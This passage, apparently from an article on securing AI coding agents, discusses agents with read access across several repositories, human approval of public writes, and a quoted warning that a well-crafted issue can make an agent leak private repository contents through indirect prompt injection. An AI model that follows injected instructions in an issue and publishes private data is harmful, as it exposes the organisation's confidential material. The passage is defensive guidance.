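Some agents need access to several repositories, for example to update a shared component everywhere it appears. An organisation can run such an agent only on requests from its own staff and keep its answers in a private repository. If the agent has to post publicly, the workflow can require a person to approve each write. That person needs to know which material is private, because a leaked paragraph may look like a helpful answer. The October release also added "enclaves", which Rojas describes as a way to prevent leaks in workflows that span repositories, but Rojas gives no test results for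 them.

Organisations tend to guard write access more carefully than read access, because a bad commit does obvious damage and reading changes nothing. This habit is dangerous when an agent answers strangers. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), advises organisations whose agents can read private repositories to treat the contents as "one well-crafted issue away from public". The warning applies most directly to agents that can also publish. Their read access across an organisation needs limits as strict as those on write access, because even a stronger sandbox can't protect data that the workflow allows the agent both to read and to post.
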